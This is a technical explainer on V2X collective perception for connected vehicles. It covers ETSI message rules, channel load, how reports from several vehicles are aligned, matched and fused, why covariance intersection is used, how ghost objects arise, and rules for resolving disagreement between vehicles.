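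### How full the channel gets

When two nearby radios transmit at the same time, receivers may lose both messages. Researchers measure this risk with the channel busy ratio, the percentage of time a radio senses that the channel is in use.

*Analysis of Message Generation Rules for Collective Perception* (Thandavarayan, Sepulcre and Gozalvez, 2019) reports simulations of the draft rules on a six-lane highway where every car had V2X. With 60 vehicles per kilometre, the channel was busy 19.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% when each car sent its full list ten times a second. With 120 vehicles per kilometre, the figures were 31.7% and 49.6%. Object awareness, the probability that a car receives at least one report of an object within a second, stayed above 0.989 for objects up to 350 m away, so the rules saved capacity with almost no loss of awareness.

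But awareness was just as high when cars sent their full lists only twice a second, which kept the channel busy only 5.6% and 11.9% of the time. The awareness measure is lenient, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 m in a second. At short distances, the draft rules gave each car about 30 reports per second of the same object, and the researchers left open whether safe driving needs that many.

*Scalable Cooperative Perception for Connected and Automated Driving* (Thandavarayan, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of reducing the load. In the first, omission, a sender leaves out an object if another station has recently reported it and it has since moved no more than 1 m and changed speed by no more than 0.5 m/s. In the second, grouping, a sender saves overhead by adding to its current message objects that would otherwise be due in the next one. In the simulation, a message took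 121 bytes before the first object and 35 bytes for each object, so overhead made up 78% of a message with one object but 20% of a message with 14. The table gives the channel busy ratio.

| Vehicles per km | Change rules only | With omission | With omission and grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 49.4% | 29.1% | 24.4% |
| 180 | 64.4% | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| 240 | 82.1% | 49.0% | 42.0% |

The load at 120 vehicles per kilometre was much higher than in the 2019 study, probably because each car now had a 360-degree sensor and so more objects to report. The best combination of omission and grouping also let cars receive reports of objects from farther away than the change rules alone did, because fewer messages collided.

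Omitting too many objects shortens the range at which cars reliably receive reports of them. Thandavarayan and colleagues cite their own earlier simulation, in which cars had a 95% chance of receiving a report of an object up to 338 m away under the change rules alone. When senders omitted objects that had moved less than 1 m since another station's report, that distance fell to 322 m. With a 4 m limit, it fell to 244 m and the channel load fell by 58%. At 130 km/h on a highway, 244 m is still about seven seconds of driving, so the lower load looks worth the shorter range.

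The result may not carry over to a crosswalk. The simulated objects were vehicles on a straight highway, the sensors detected every vehicle in their line of sight, and the rules included neither the 4-degree limit nor the quality threshold. According to the survey by Lyu and colleagues, Andreani and colleagues used recordings from real sensors and found that more realistic detection produced fewer objects and much smaller messages. The highway simulations may therefore overstate both the load on the channel and how much cars would learn from the messages.

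### Leaving out what others have reported

When the channel is too full, a radio's general congestion control delays or drops whole messages without regard to their content. In the 2023 simulation, this raised the average age of a message on arrival from less than 6 ms to as much as 130 ms under the change rules. ETSI offers a more selective method for stations that can use several channels. These stations should leave out the objects with the lowest value of information, an estimate of how much a report would add to what others already know. They can send the omitted objects on another channel, but this helps only receivers that listen to it.

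ETSI lists eight possible ways to calculate this value. In one, the value falls as the sender receives more messages about the object from others. In another, it is the distance the object has moved since another station last reported it. A third takes the sender's own quality score and subtracts the highest score received from others. If the pole reports the pedestrian with a score of 14 and Car 1's own score is 10, the value of Car 1's report is −4, and it is among the first to be dropped.

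This saves capacity, but Car 1 judges the value of its report only by the messages it has received. If a truck blocks the pole's signal to Car 4, only Car 1's report could have reached Car 4. Lyu and colleagues give a similar warning in their survey about a method that omits an object if a nearby station has already reported it. The method reduced channel load by up to 90% in simulations by Delooz and colleagues, but vehicles far from the object or with a blocked view could miss important updates.

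Omitting a repeated detection also removes evidence. ETSI notes that with enough independent sources, a receiver may be able to identify corrupted or manipulated data. If Car 1 doesn't report the pedestrian because the pole already has, Car 4 receives one report instead of two matching ones and cannot tell whether Car 1 also detected the pedestrian.

The loss is greatest when two sources disagree. *Accuracy and relevance* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on discussions with the ETSI working group and proposes two functions for calculating the value. Both compare the sender's estimate of an object with the estimate that other stations should have from earlier messages. One function compares only the precision of the two estimates. If Car 1 places the pedestrian on the road and earlier messages place them on the footpath with equal precision, this function gives Car 1's report a low value,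 even though the report could change Car 4's decision.

*The Value of Disagreement* adds a term for such conflicts. It uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of how much two probability distributions p and q overlap:

BC = ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 when they hardly overlap, so 1 − BC measures disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. For two normal distributions in one dimension with the same standard deviation σ and a distance d between their centres, BC = exp(−d² / (8σ²)). If two stations place the pedestrian 1.5 m apart and σ is 0.5 m, the disagreement is 0.68. If σ is 1.5 m, the disagreement falls to 0.12 because the estimates are less precise and their distributions overlap more.

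In one example from Lyu and colleagues, a sender could report only two of three objects. One of the three was a pedestrian whose position was in dispute. Both older functions left the pedestrian out, while the new one included them by a small margin, with a score of 0.32 against 0.29 for the object it left out. Such conflicts were rare in the real traffic recordings they analysed, at 0.4% to 0.5% of object states, but the analysis assumed identical sensors and a perfect radio link, which would hide several causes of disagreement. As of November 2026, ETSI had not chosen a function.

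Even with a good function, the system must still divide the channel between senders. A car on a quiet street may get the same capacity as a car at a busy junction, which has far more to report. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lyu, Schiegg and colleagues (2026) let each car raise the minimum value an object needs to be reported when its objects do not fit its share of the channel, and lower it when there is room. In their simulations, this increased the total value of the reports sent, most of all when some cars had much more valuable information than others. But the simulated values came from assumed distributions, so the result depends on real cars being able to judge value well.

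Receivers also have limited processing capacity. *Frugal Collective Perception* (2026) criticises ETSI's rules because they control the load on the channel but don't account for the work of processing the messages. A report that reaches Car 4 in time is useless if the car's computer processes it too late.

### When an object is missing

If Car 4 receives a message from Car 3 that contains no pedestrian, Car 3 may have found the crosswalk empty, but the sending rules allow several other explanations.

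| Why the object is missing | How long this can last under the default settings |
|---|---|
| Car 3's sensors have not detected it | Indefinitely |
| Its quality score is 3 or less | Until the score rises again, at the latest when Car 3 has known the object for 1.2 s |
| It has not changed enough since the last report | Up to about 0.5 s for a pedestrian and 1 s for a vehicle |
| Its value of information is low and the channel is full | Ten generation events in a row (1 to 10 s) if Car 3 applies ETSI's optional limit |

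Car 3's message may also simply get lost on the way.

A receiver can keep track of unchanged objects by remembering earlier reports. In a simulation for *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a roadside unit gathered reports for one second when cars followed ETSI's rules, but for only a tenth of a second when they sent everything. A car that has just come into radio range has no earlier reports, so it needs at least a second to build a reasonably complete list.

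The message also includes the total number of objects the sender knows of. If Car 3 knows of seven objects and Car 4 has received reports of only five, Car 4 can tell that two are missing. The total does not show where those two are, and a group of pedestrians that Car 3 reports as a single object counts as one.

To indicate that the crosswalk is empty, Car 3 has to make a claim about the area itself, which it can do only in a perception region. Car 3 gives the region's shape and its confidence that it would correctly detect objects and unoccupied space there. It can give these in a sensor's description or in a separate region that overrides that description. If the region covers the crosswalk with high confidence and Car 3 has reported no object there, Car 4 has evidence that nobody is on it. This confidence differs from the probability that the crosswalk is empty, which also depends on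 how likely a pedestrian was to be there before Car 3 looked.

Car 3 can strengthen the claim by stating how many objects it detects in the region. The count includes objects left out of the message, so a count of zero rules out a pedestrian that the car detected but didn't report. But the count is optional, as is the confidence in a sensor's description. ETSI requires a separate region when coverage differs from the description in a "relevant" way, but doesn't define how large the difference must be. It recommends at most eight regions per message.

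Car 3 cannot see behind the van, so for each region it states whether its confidence also applies to the shadows behind detected objects. If it does not, Car 4 has to work out the shadows by drawing lines from Car 3's sensor past the outer corners of each reported object, out to the end of the sensor's range. It must treat everything between those lines and behind the object as unknown. The shadow widens with distance. A van that presents a width of 2 m to a sensor 10 m away hides a strip 6 m wide at 30 m from the sensor, enough to cover a crosswalk from one side to the other.

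This calculation works only if Car 4 knows about the van. Car 3 may report a parked van only once a second, and the van's dimensions are optional. If Car 4 has received Car 3's sensor description but not yet the report of the van, it will calculate that Car 3 has a clear view of the crosswalk and take the absence of a pedestrian as evidence that nobody is there. ETSI therefore makes receivers responsible for keeping track of objects from earlier messages when they calculate shadows. If no sender reports walls and hedges as objects, Car 3 has to leave the area they hide out of its region or give that area a lower confidence.

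For a sensor on a tall pole, ETSI calls for the same calculation in three dimensions. The sensor's data can then show that most of the crosswalk is empty, but not the strip right behind the van, where a pedestrian might be about to step out.

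## Matching and merging reports of the same object

Suppose Car 1 and the pole each report a pedestrian near the crosswalk, and the two positions are 1.5 m apart. There may be one pedestrian or two, and Car 4's software must determine which before it can plan around them. It works in three steps. Alignment converts the reports to the same coordinate system and time. Matching, which engineers call association, groups the reports that describe the same object. Merging, or fusion, combines each group into one estimate.

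### Aligning place and time

Car 1's sensors measure where the pedestrian is relative to the car. To convert this into distances east and north, Car 1's software has to know which way the car is facing. An error in that heading swings every reported object around the car:

sideways error = distance × sin(heading error)

A heading error of 1 degree shifts the reported position of a pedestrian 10 m away by 0.17 m, and that of one 50 m away by about 0.9 m, which is enough to move someone from the kerb into the lane. Car 4 then converts the report into its own coordinates to compare it with its detections, which adds the errors in Car 4's position and heading.

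Shan, Narula and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception*, describe a receiver built at the University of Sydney that includes both cars' position and heading errors in the uncertainty of each object. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. Across the line of sight, the sender's part is:

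variance = (sensor error)² + (position error)² + (distance × heading error in radians)²

In one simulation, the standard deviations were 0.2 m for the sensor, 0.25 m for the car's position and 0.5 degrees for its heading. For an object 50 m away, these combine to 0.54 m. A car that reported only its sensor's accuracy would therefore seem almost three times as precise as it is.

To match reports of a moving object, the receiver has to account for when each detection was made as well as where. A car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) covers 2.8 m in 200 ms. The receiver can correct for this by adding speed × elapsed time to the reported position. The correction assumes constant speed, so if the car is braking at 6 m/s², the corrected position is 0.12 m too far ahead after 200 ms and 3 m too far ahead after a second. The receiver also has to increase the position's uncertainty as the delay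 grows. If the reported speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, a 200 ms delay adds a position error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m.

Sometimes a report arrives after the receiver has used a newer one. To handle this in *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm for Multi-Source Bird's Eye View*, Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues (2025) store a short history of each object's estimates. Their software goes back to the last estimate before the late measurement, adds the measurement, and recalculates everything up to the present. It discards reports more than 500 ms out of sync. In their tests, this method was hardly better than treating all reports within 100 ms as simultaneous, with average position errors of 0.51 m versus 0.53 m at the lowest noise level. But the delays in their data were no longer than 100 ms, and the average message on a congested channel can be older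 than that.

### Deciding which reports belong together

A distance in metres says little about whether two reports describe the same object, because it has to be judged against their accuracy. Suppose one car places an object 40 m from the stop line with a standard deviation of 2 m, and another places an object at 43 m with a standard deviation of 4 m. The receiver divides the difference by the combined standard deviation:

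d = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) = 3 / √(4 + 16) = 0.67

Two reports of one object would often differ by this much. If both standard deviations were 0.3 m, d would be 7.1, and the reports would almost certainly describe two objects, unless one of the senders had overstated its accuracy. In two or three dimensions, the same calculation uses covariance matrices and gives the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (p₁ − p₂)ᵀ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹ (p₁ − p₂)

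Here p₁ and p₂ are the two positions, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices. *A Late Collaborative Perception Framework for 3D Multi-Object and Multi-Source Association* (Fadili, Ghaoui and colleagues, 2025) combines this distance with how well the objects' sizes and headings agree. Position has a weight of 0.5, heading 0.3 and size 0.2.

When several objects are close together, the receiver has to consider all possible pairs at once. Suppose two pedestrians are walking along the crosswalk. Car 1 places them at 0 m and 1.0 m, and the pole places them at 0.8 m and 2.2 m. A greedy method matches the closest pair first, which is Car 1's second pedestrian and the pole's first, 0.2 m apart. The two remaining reports are 2.2 m apart. If the software rejects pairs more than 1.5 m apart, it leaves both unmatched, and Car 4's list contains three pedestrians.

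An assignment algorithm instead finds the set of pairs with the lowest total distance. Matching the pedestrians in walking order gives 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 m, while the greedy choice gives 0.2 + 2.2 = 2.4 m. The walking-order match is probably correct, since a shift of about a metre in one sender's coordinates would explain both differences. With ten objects in each list there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair them, but the Hungarian and Jonker-Volgenant algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

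Many systems match boxes by how much they overlap, which works better for cars than for people. If two reports of a 4.5 m long car are 0.7 m apart lengthwise, their boxes still overlap by 73%. But if two reports of a 0.6 m wide pedestrian are 0.7 m apart sideways, their boxes don't overlap at all. A system that uses an overlap threshold suited to cars will therefore often list the same pedestrian twice.

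A missed match produces a duplicate like this, but a wrong match can be worse. If one person is standing on the kerb and another is on the road 2 m away, merging their reports produces a single person between them, where nobody is standing. Fadili, Ghaoui and colleagues keep every report that has no match because they would rather have a false object than lose a real one. That is the right preference at a crosswalk, though the extra objects can make a car brake unnecessarily.

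The receiver can avoid repeating the whole search for every message. Shan and colleagues store the number that each sender uses for an object, so the next report with that number goes straight to the same track. This saves computing time, but a wrong match can persist from one message to the next. The shortcut also stops working when the sender renumbers its objects.

### Averaging by accuracy

Once the receiver has decided that two reports describe the same object, it can average them. The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

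x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

For the estimates of 40 m and 43 m, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the first counts four times as much as the second:

x = (40/4 + 43/16) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 40.6 m

σ = √(1 / (1/4 + 1/16)) = 1.8 m

The merged estimate is more precise than either report alone. Even the less precise report helps a little, provided that its error is independent of the other's and both senders have stated their accuracy correctly.

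Suppose the second sender reports a standard deviation of 1 m when the true value is 4 m. The average moves to 42.4 m, and the receiver calculates its standard deviation as 0.9 m when it is actually 3.2 m. The merged estimate is therefore less precise than the first report alone, but appears more than twice as precise.

A Kalman filter applies the same weighting over time. It predicts where the object should be now, treats the prediction and the new report as two estimates, and merges them. It bases its next prediction on the result.

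A vehicle's heading needs separate treatment because lidar detectors often confuse a vehicle's front and back. If one sender reports that a car is facing north and another reports that it is facing south, averaging the two headings could give east, across the road. A receiver can avoid this by using the heading from the report with the highest confidence.

### A test on real recordings

Redmill and Srinivasan of Ohio State University tested inverse-variance merging in *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (2025). They used V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two connected vehicles on roads in Columbus, Ohio. Its test set has 3,986 frames. Their lidar detector predicts a variance for each number that describes a box. The receiver groups boxes with an overlap of at least 0.15, averages each group, and removes objects whose merged position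 or size is too uncertain.

In standard late fusion, vehicles share finished detections. The method keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it substantially, even when a deleted box is closer to the truth. The new method raised average precision from 55.0 to 70.2 at an overlap threshold of 0.5 (a relative gain of 27.4%) and from 26.7 to 39.7 at 0.7 (a relative gain of 48.6%).

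Much of the improvement may have come from a better detector. The figures for standard late fusion come from the original V2V4Real paper, in which a single vehicle scored 39.8 and 22.0 at the two thresholds. Redmill and Srinivasan's detector scored 48.2 and 32.2 on a single vehicle. At the stricter threshold, one vehicle with the new detector did better than two vehicles with the old detector and standard late fusion. Sharing added 7.5 points to the new detector's score at that threshold and 4.7 to the old one's. Comparing these gains is a fairer way to judge the two merging methods, though still a rough one.

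The choice of weights also mattered little. Averaging boxes weighted by the detector's confidence scores gave 69.0 and 38.5. Weighting by inverse variance instead raised these to 69.8 and 39.0, and removing uncertain objects raised them to 70.2 and 39.7.

The overall scores don't show the large difference between near and distant vehicles. The table gives average precision at the 0.7 threshold, with uncertain objects removed in every case.

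| Distance from the receiving car | Alone | Merged | Merged, with the other car's data one frame old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 52.2 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| 30–50 m | 23.9 | 33.7 | 29.3 |
| 50–100 m | 4.7 | 34.3 | 16.3 |
| All distances | 32.7 | 39.7 | 33.9 |

Beyond 50 m, the car detected few vehicles well alone, so almost any report helped. Within 30 m, merging made the results worse because the car could already locate nearby vehicles accurately, and the other car's reports pulled its boxes away from their true positions. Correct weights should prevent this on average. Redmill and Srinivasan attribute the problem to the variances their detector predicts. The detector also works only from its own car's laser returns, which contain no information about the accuracy of that car's estimate of its own position.

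At a threshold of 0.7, a lengthwise error of 0.8 m makes the box of a 4.5 m long car fail. The overall gain from sharing also depends heavily on alignment in time. Data one frame old reduced it from 7.0 points to 1.2.

Redmill and Srinivasan also compared the predicted uncertainties with the actual errors and fitted a correction on separate data. Along one horizontal axis, the correction reduced the average difference between the typical and predicted errors from 47% to 34%. For heading, the difference was still more than five times the predicted error. A receiver that uses these predicted uncertainties as weights is relying on rough estimates.

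The better detections helped the car follow vehicles over time. A standard tracking score rose from 29.3 with the original late fusion to 39.3 with the new detections and a similar tracker. Deleting old tracks based on confidence instead of age raised it to 41.5.

### Tests with known errors

It is hard to tell poor merging from poor detection in recordings, so Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues did not use a detector. They added random errors to the true boxes of about 145,000 labelled objects from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, to imitate two sources, one at the car and one at a random location. The standard deviation of the position error was 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 m at the sensor and grew by 1 cm per metre of distance.

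At these three noise levels, one source alone had average position errors of 0.72, 1.10 and 1.73 m. Merging two equally noisy sources reduced them to 0.51, 0.80 and 1.29 m. In theory, merging two equally noisy, independent sources reduces the error by a factor of √2, or about 29%. The measured reductions were 29%, 27% and 25%, so the method achieved nearly all the available gain.

When one source had the lowest noise level and the other the highest, merging gave an error of 0.67 m, only slightly better than the 0.72 m from the less noisy source alone. The heading error rose from 3.1 to 4.4 degrees, which correct weighting should also have prevented.

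The precision of Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues' method stayed between 99.5% and 100%. The standard method, which matches reports by a fixed overlap, did much worse. Its precision was 50% at the middle noise level because it failed to match the two reports of almost every object and so listed nearly everything twice. Matching by a fixed distance of 3 m gave a precision of about 93% at that level and 78% at the highest.

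Those near-perfect figures do not mean that every match was correct, as the three-dimensional tests by Fadili, Ghaoui and colleagues show by including a version with perfect matching.

| Standard deviation of the added position error | Average position error, with the method's own matching | Average position error, with perfect matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.99 m | 0.97 m |
| 1.5 m | 2.34 m | 2.10 m |
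| 3.0 m | 4.83 m | 3.81 m |

At the highest noise level, wrong matches added a metre to the average error, yet precision was still 100%. The tests identified each merged object by its label, so an object could count as correct however far it was from its true position, even if it had been merged with the wrong neighbour.

The conditions were also favourable. Both sources reported every object with the right class, and the merging software had the correct error sizes. No sender had a lasting position error that shifted all its objects in the same direction. The results show what the method can do when the stated accuracies are right, but the Ohio recordings suggest that getting those accuracies right is harder than merging the reports.

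### Counting one observation twice

Inverse-variance merging assumes that the errors in the reports are independent. Suppose Car 1 reports the pedestrian with a standard deviation of 2 m. Car 2 has not detected the pedestrian, but it adds Car 1's report to its own list and sends that list on. Car 4 now has two reports that agree perfectly, and merges them:

σ = √(1 / (1/4 + 1/4)) = 1.4 m

Nobody has made a second observation, so the true standard deviation is still 2 m.

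The error grows quickly if cars keep exchanging their merged estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) illustrates this with two cars that start with the same estimate of a stationary person's position, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and take turns sending each other their current estimate. The first message reduces the receiver's stated standard deviation to 1.4 m, and the second reduces the other car's to 1.2 m. After ten messages, the car that received the last one states a standard deviation of 0.17 m, although neither car has measured anything new.

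False precision like this also disrupts matching. Suppose the pole now reports the pedestrian 1.5 m from the cars' estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the cars' estimate has the correct standard deviation of 2 m, the scaled distance is 0.7 and the receiver matches the two. The scaled distance rises to 4.4 if that standard deviation is understated as 0.17 m, so the receiver would probably add a second pedestrian to its list.

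Reports can be linked in less obvious ways, such as by sharing an error. If an error in Car 1's satellite position shifts ten successive reports by a metre in the same direction, averaging them will not remove the shift.

One solution is to record where each piece of information came from, but Shan and colleagues note that the ETSI message has no fields for this. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, add that tracking which sensor supplied what quickly becomes impossible in a large V2X network.

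Another solution is for senders to report only new detections from their own sensors, not merged estimates. Shan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four cars, a roadside unit and nine pedestrians. For pedestrians whom the unit could detect but the receiving car could not, the software calculated a standard deviation of 0.42 to 0.45 m when the unit sent its tracks and 0.17 to 0.18 m when it sent individual detections. The results do not compare the estimates with the pedestrians' true positions. The roadside unit's position was also known almost perfectly, whereas a moving car's detections would share the error in its own position and so be less independent. Shan and colleagues do not recommend the approach for cars, because a track also gives speed and heading and takes less radio capacity.

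### Merging without knowing what is shared

The standard remedy is covariance intersection, which gives a safe result even if the receiver does not know how the errors are related. For a single quantity, the formulas are:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

x = σ² × (ω x₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω) x₂/σ₂²)

The receiver chooses the value of ω between 0 and 1 that makes the merged uncertainty smallest. Because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to 1, the method never counts shared information more than once. Merging two copies of a 2 m estimate correctly gives 2 m for every value of ω.

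With several quantities, such as distances east and north, covariance matrices replace the variances:

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

Forsling and colleagues explain that the method guarantees the merged estimate won't understate its uncertainty if neither original estimate does, however the errors in the two originals are related. The guarantee does not cover cases where a sender overstates its accuracy or where reports of different objects are matched by mistake.

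Covariance intersection loses some precision. For the estimates of 40 m and 43 m, the best choice is ω = 1, so the receiver keeps 40 m with a standard deviation of 2 m and ignores the second report. If the reports were in fact independent, merging them as independent would have given 40.6 m with a standard deviation of 1.8 m. The loss is greater for two equally precise estimates of a single quantity, because independent merging would halve the variance and covariance intersection leaves it unchanged. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes this loss to not knowing the correlation, and so treats it as a reason to measure the correlation.

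Covariance intersection helps more when each report is precise in the direction where the other is weak. Suppose Car 1 knows the pedestrian's east-west position to within 0.5 m but the north-south position only to within 2 m, and the pole's report has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 0.7 m in both directions, compared with 2 m in each report's weak direction. Merging the reports as if they were independent would give about 0.5 m. It is therefore still worth combining two sensors whose lines of sight cross, but a second car directly behind the first adds little.

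A receiver can use different methods to merge different kinds of data. Shan and colleagues merge individual detections with an ordinary filter and use covariance intersection only for tracks, which may contain shared information. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends covariance intersection as a cautious fallback when independence is in doubt.

### How merging creates ghost objects

Even careful averaging cannot help if the receiver groups the reports wrongly. Researchers at Universidad Miguel Hernández in Elche, Spain, studied this in two sets of simulations, the second with Toyota. They simulated a four-lane, 5 km highway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, using more than 1,000 ten-second runs for each setting. Every vehicle had five sensors with a range of 200 m, and connected vehicles sent reports of all their detected objects ten times a second. The receiver matched objects with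 a greedy method and merged the matched reports by covariance intersection.

In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025) gave half of the vehicles V2X and counted a vehicle as detected if the merged list placed it within 5 m of its true position. A car using only its own sensors detected about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m, mostly because other vehicles blocked its view. With error-free sharing, it detected about 98% at any distance up to 500 m. When the sensors were very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 5 m for an object 100 m away, detection fell to 50% without sharing and about 75% with it.

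Sharing therefore helped the car detect real vehicles even when the data was poor, but it also added vehicles that did not exist. The researchers compared the number of objects on the merged list with the number in an error-free simulation, for each 50 m band of distance from the car. The list had on average one object too many per band with accurate sensors and a satellite positioning error of 2 m, and four too many with noisy sensors. At 60 vehicles per kilometre, a band that includes the road both ahead and behind holds only about six real vehicles.

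In the second study, *Fusion or Confusion?*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025) varied the share of connected vehicles. They found ghost objects even in the most accurate setting, where the satellite error had a standard deviation of 0.5 m and a sensor's error was only 10 cm at 100 m. They trace these ghosts to a rule that prevents the matching software from grouping two objects from the same source. The rule is sensible, because a sender that lists two objects has presumably detected two. But if two objects in a sender's list are close together and one is matched to the receiver's own track of a vehicle, the other cannot join that group. If it matches no other object, it stays on the receiver's list as a separate object.

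An error in the sender's position can produce such a leftover. Suppose Car 4 detects two cars side by side, the left one at 0 m across the road and the right one at 3.5 m. A sender reports the same two cars, but its position error moves both 2 m to the right, to 2 m and 5.5 m. The greedy method matches the closest pair, which is the sender's left car and Car 4's right car, 1.5 m apart. The sender's right car can't join that group and is 5.5 m from Car 4's left car, so it stays unmatched. Car 4's list now has a third car, in a lane that may be empty.

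In the most accurate setting, ghosts appeared only within range of the receiving car's own sensors, as expected if they come from combining onboard tracks with received ones. Ghosts in this area also matter most for braking. Many are probably duplicates of real vehicles. The researchers allowed only one match per real vehicle, so a duplicate a metre from a real car counted as a ghost. A duplicate that largely overlaps the real car may do little harm, but one in the next lane could make a car brake or swerve unnecessarily.

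The car detected more vehicles when there were more senders. With 30% of vehicles connected, it detected more than 88% of the vehicles up to 300 m away, and with 50% it detected more than 97%. But the number of ghosts also grew, sharply when the sensors were noisy. Position errors for correctly detected vehicles within 50 m grew too, which fits the loss at close range in the Ohio recordings. Larger satellite errors reduced the share of vehicles detected by only about 2% but strongly affected the number of ghosts. A test that counts only the real objects a system finds would therefore miss most of the damage.

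The highway simulations tested a different problem from the tests by Fadili and colleagues, which found near-perfect precision, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Fadili and colleagues merged two sources with a separate random error for each object, and accounted for the stated uncertainty when matching. In the highway simulations, several cars often reported the same vehicle, each car's satellite positioning error shifted all its objects together, and the greedy method compared plain distances in metres. A better matching method might produce fewer ghosts than the simulations showed, but the shared shift is a realistic problem that the other tests left out.

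Because the shift is the same for all of a sender's objects, a receiver can estimate it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that each vehicle keep a running estimate of its position and heading relative to every other vehicle it cooperates with, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. In the example of the two cars side by side, both reports are 2 m too far to the right, and subtracting the shift before matching would remove the ghost. But to measure the shift from the reports, the receiver needs objects that both vehicles can detect. If the sender is around a corner and its view does not overlap with the receiver's, its reports are especially valuable, but the receiver has no shared object to use in correcting them.

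## When vehicles disagree: following the best-placed or the majority

A receiver can average two reports of a pedestrian's position, but not two reports that disagree about whether a pedestrian is there. If Car 1 reports a pedestrian on the crosswalk while Cars 3 and 4 detect nobody, Car 4 still has to brake or drive on. It could follow the majority and conclude, by two to one, that the crosswalk is empty, or it could follow Car 1, the best-placed car. Saidi proposed ranking vehicles in this way, and *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) formalizes and simulates the idea. The paper borrows from social epistemology, the study of how knowledge and error spread through groups of people.

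### Ranking the vehicles

The ranking uses quality attributes, which are measurable features of a vehicle's view, such as its distance to the pedestrian. Vehicle A dominates vehicle B if A is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. In the four-car scene, Car 1 dominates the other three, and Cars 2 and 3 both dominate Car 4. Car 2 has a better angle than Car 3 but is farther away, so neither dominates the other and the two are incomparable. A vehicle's experts are the vehicles that dominate it.

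With this definition, nobody has to decide how many metres of distance a degree of angle is worth. The drawback is that many pairs are incomparable. If there are d attributes and they are unrelated to each other, the chance that one of two vehicles dominates the other is:

2 × (1/2)ᵈ

When attributes are unrelated, the chance that one of two vehicles is better than the other on all of them is 50% for two attributes and 6% for five. In a group of 20 vehicles with two unrelated attributes, the chance that one vehicle is the best on both is only 5%.

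Both papers model the ranking as a lattice, a partial order in which any two members have a common upper point that combines the better value of each attribute. For Cars 2 and 3, that point has Car 2's angle and Car 3's distance. Saidi and colleagues define the most expert vehicle as the top point of the lattice, but if Car 1 drives away, no car occupies that point. To apply their rules, they follow one path through the lattice to get a list from best to worst, which imposes an order on vehicles that the lattice does not rank against each other.

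### Four rules

| Rule | Whose beliefs a vehicle considers | When it changes its own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Most-expert | The top vehicle's | When the top vehicle disagrees with it |
| n-expert | Those of n better-placed vehicles | When all n disagree with it |
| Majority | The whole group's, including its own | When most of the group disagree with it |
| Gravity-point | Those of the vehicles closest to it in quality, both better and worse | When most of this subgroup disagree with it |

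Saidi points out that the most-expert rule spreads one vehicle's mistake to all the others, while the majority rule gives a distant car with a poor angle as much weight as the car at the kerb.

Beliefs pass down the list from the top. Under the two-expert rule, each vehicle looks at the final beliefs of the two vehicles directly above it. If x is a vehicle's original belief and y its final one, then for the vehicle in place i:

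yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ if yᵢ₋₁ = yᵢ₋₂

yᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

If the top two vehicles agree, the third adopts their belief. The fourth then adopts it too, because the second and third agree, and so on down the list. The top two vehicles, when they agree, therefore determine the belief of a group of any size. If they disagree, the third vehicle keeps its own belief, and the first two adjacent vehicles in the list that agree determine the belief of every vehicle below them.

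The result can therefore depend on how incomparable vehicles are ordered, even when the observations are the same and both orders respect the ranking. Suppose Cars 1 and 2 have detected the pedestrian, while Cars 3 and 4, behind the van, have not. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the first two agree, and Car 4 learns of the pedestrian. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, Cars 1 and 3 disagree, so Car 2 keeps its own belief. Car 4 then looks at Cars 3 and 2, which also disagree, and keeps its belief that the crosswalk is empty.

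Saidi and colleagues print a different formula from the one above. Taken literally, it only changes "true" to "false". Applied to "a pedestrian is on the crosswalk", it could erase a correct warning but never pass one on. They probably intended a rule that works in both directions, because their text describes one, their main example changes beliefs from false to true, and their proof that beliefs converge depends on it. But their table of example cases follows the one-way version, so an engineer could easily build the wrong rule. Even the two-way rule erases a correct warning if both vehicles above the one that gives it have missed the pedestrian.

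### Drawing the rules as diagrams

Saidi and colleagues represent the rules as binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions. Each node stands for one vehicle's belief and has one arrow for true and one for false. The arrows lead to other nodes and finally to an end point, which gives the last vehicle's belief. A complete chart for three vehicles has eight paths, and each additional vehicle doubles the number of paths.

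When the best vehicle comes first, most of the chart is unnecessary. Under the most-expert rule, one question is enough. Under the two-expert rule with three vehicles, questioning stops after the first two if they agree. Otherwise, the third vehicle's belief decides.

The same chart describes a majority vote among three vehicles, since the third vote breaks any tie between the first two. So in a group of three, the two rules always give the last vehicle the same belief. They can differ only in larger groups or for the first two vehicles, which keep their own beliefs under the two-expert rule.

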